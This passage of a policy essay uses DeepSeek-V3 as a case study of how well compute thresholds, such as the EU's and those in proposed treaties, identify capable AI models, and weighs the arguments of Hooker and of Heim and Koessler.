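The EU's procedure formally provides for predictions of this kind. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission asks such providers for actual or forecast benchmark results, and says forecasts can be based on scaling analyses, for example. Providers can use their own earlier models and experiments, so their errors should be closer to the 1 to 4 points typical within a family than to the inspector's 10. But a provider that wants its model to look weak could choose reference models that lower the prediction. For DeepSeek-V3, switching between Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 as the reference changes the prediction by 7 points.

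Erben and colleagues suggest inferring a model's compute from its scores and investigating models that score unusually well for their declared compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the compute inferred from its MMLU score is above the EU's threshold with all four reference sets. That would have been a sound reason to test the model. But a regulator who took the estimate at face value would have accused DeepSeek of hiding compute, even though the declared chip-hours and the model's public design support the company's figure.

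### The dispute over compute thresholds

Five months before DeepSeek-V3 came out, Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people who rely on compute overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

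Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but think Hooker's essay misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They want to use compute as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and test results, not compute, would determine which safety measures they need. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training, it is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it. Developers also can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, since that generally makes a model weaker.

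The compute-only estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was 10 points too low, which supports Hooker's argument about prediction. An MMLU score doesn't measure danger, though, so the case provides little direct evidence about the link between compute and risk.

Heim and Koessler judge effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, to be a better proxy for risk than training compute but much harder to measure. The evidence from DeepSeek-V3 supports them on measurement. Outsiders could check DeepSeek's declared compute to within about a factor of two, while estimates of the model's dense-equivalent size differ by a factor of five.

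The most important errors are the models that the compute threshold misses. If the threshold catches a harmless model by mistake, testing can clear it, but a capable model that the threshold misses is never tested. DeepSeek-V3 is such a miss if the aim is to examine every model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B.

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and Falcon-180B, which scored only 69.6% on MMLU. It would also add to a workload that is growing anyway. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

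#### Responses since DeepSeek-V3

Erben and colleagues, including Heim, cite DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as the latest examples of algorithms lowering the compute needed for a given capability. They still recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that regulators can examine only a limited number of models and should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their own example is hard to reconcile with this recommendation, because DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP yet ranked fifth of 87 models on Epoch AI's index at its release. In response to Hooker, they say the Commission can classify smaller models individually, but this works only if somebody is testing models below the threshold.

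Heim's two papers also differ on how efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler thought the link between compute and risk might shift gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The later study warns that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. DeepSeek-V3 fits the gradual account better than its reception suggests, because DeepSeek-V2 had shown most of the same advantage on MMLU seven months earlier. A regulator would have had time to react, but only if it tracked DeepSeek's models separately from Meta's.

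Other recent papers describe gains that training compute does not reflect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and fine-tuning, and DeepSeek's chat models benefited from both. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model below a threshold could match those above it by using more compute to answer each question. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* reviews places any obligation on this compute.

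*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposed international treaties that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, set at 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. DeepSeek-V3's training compute exceeds only the lowest of these limits. The argument for using compute as a first filter doesn't apply to these bans, because no later test would correct their mistakes.
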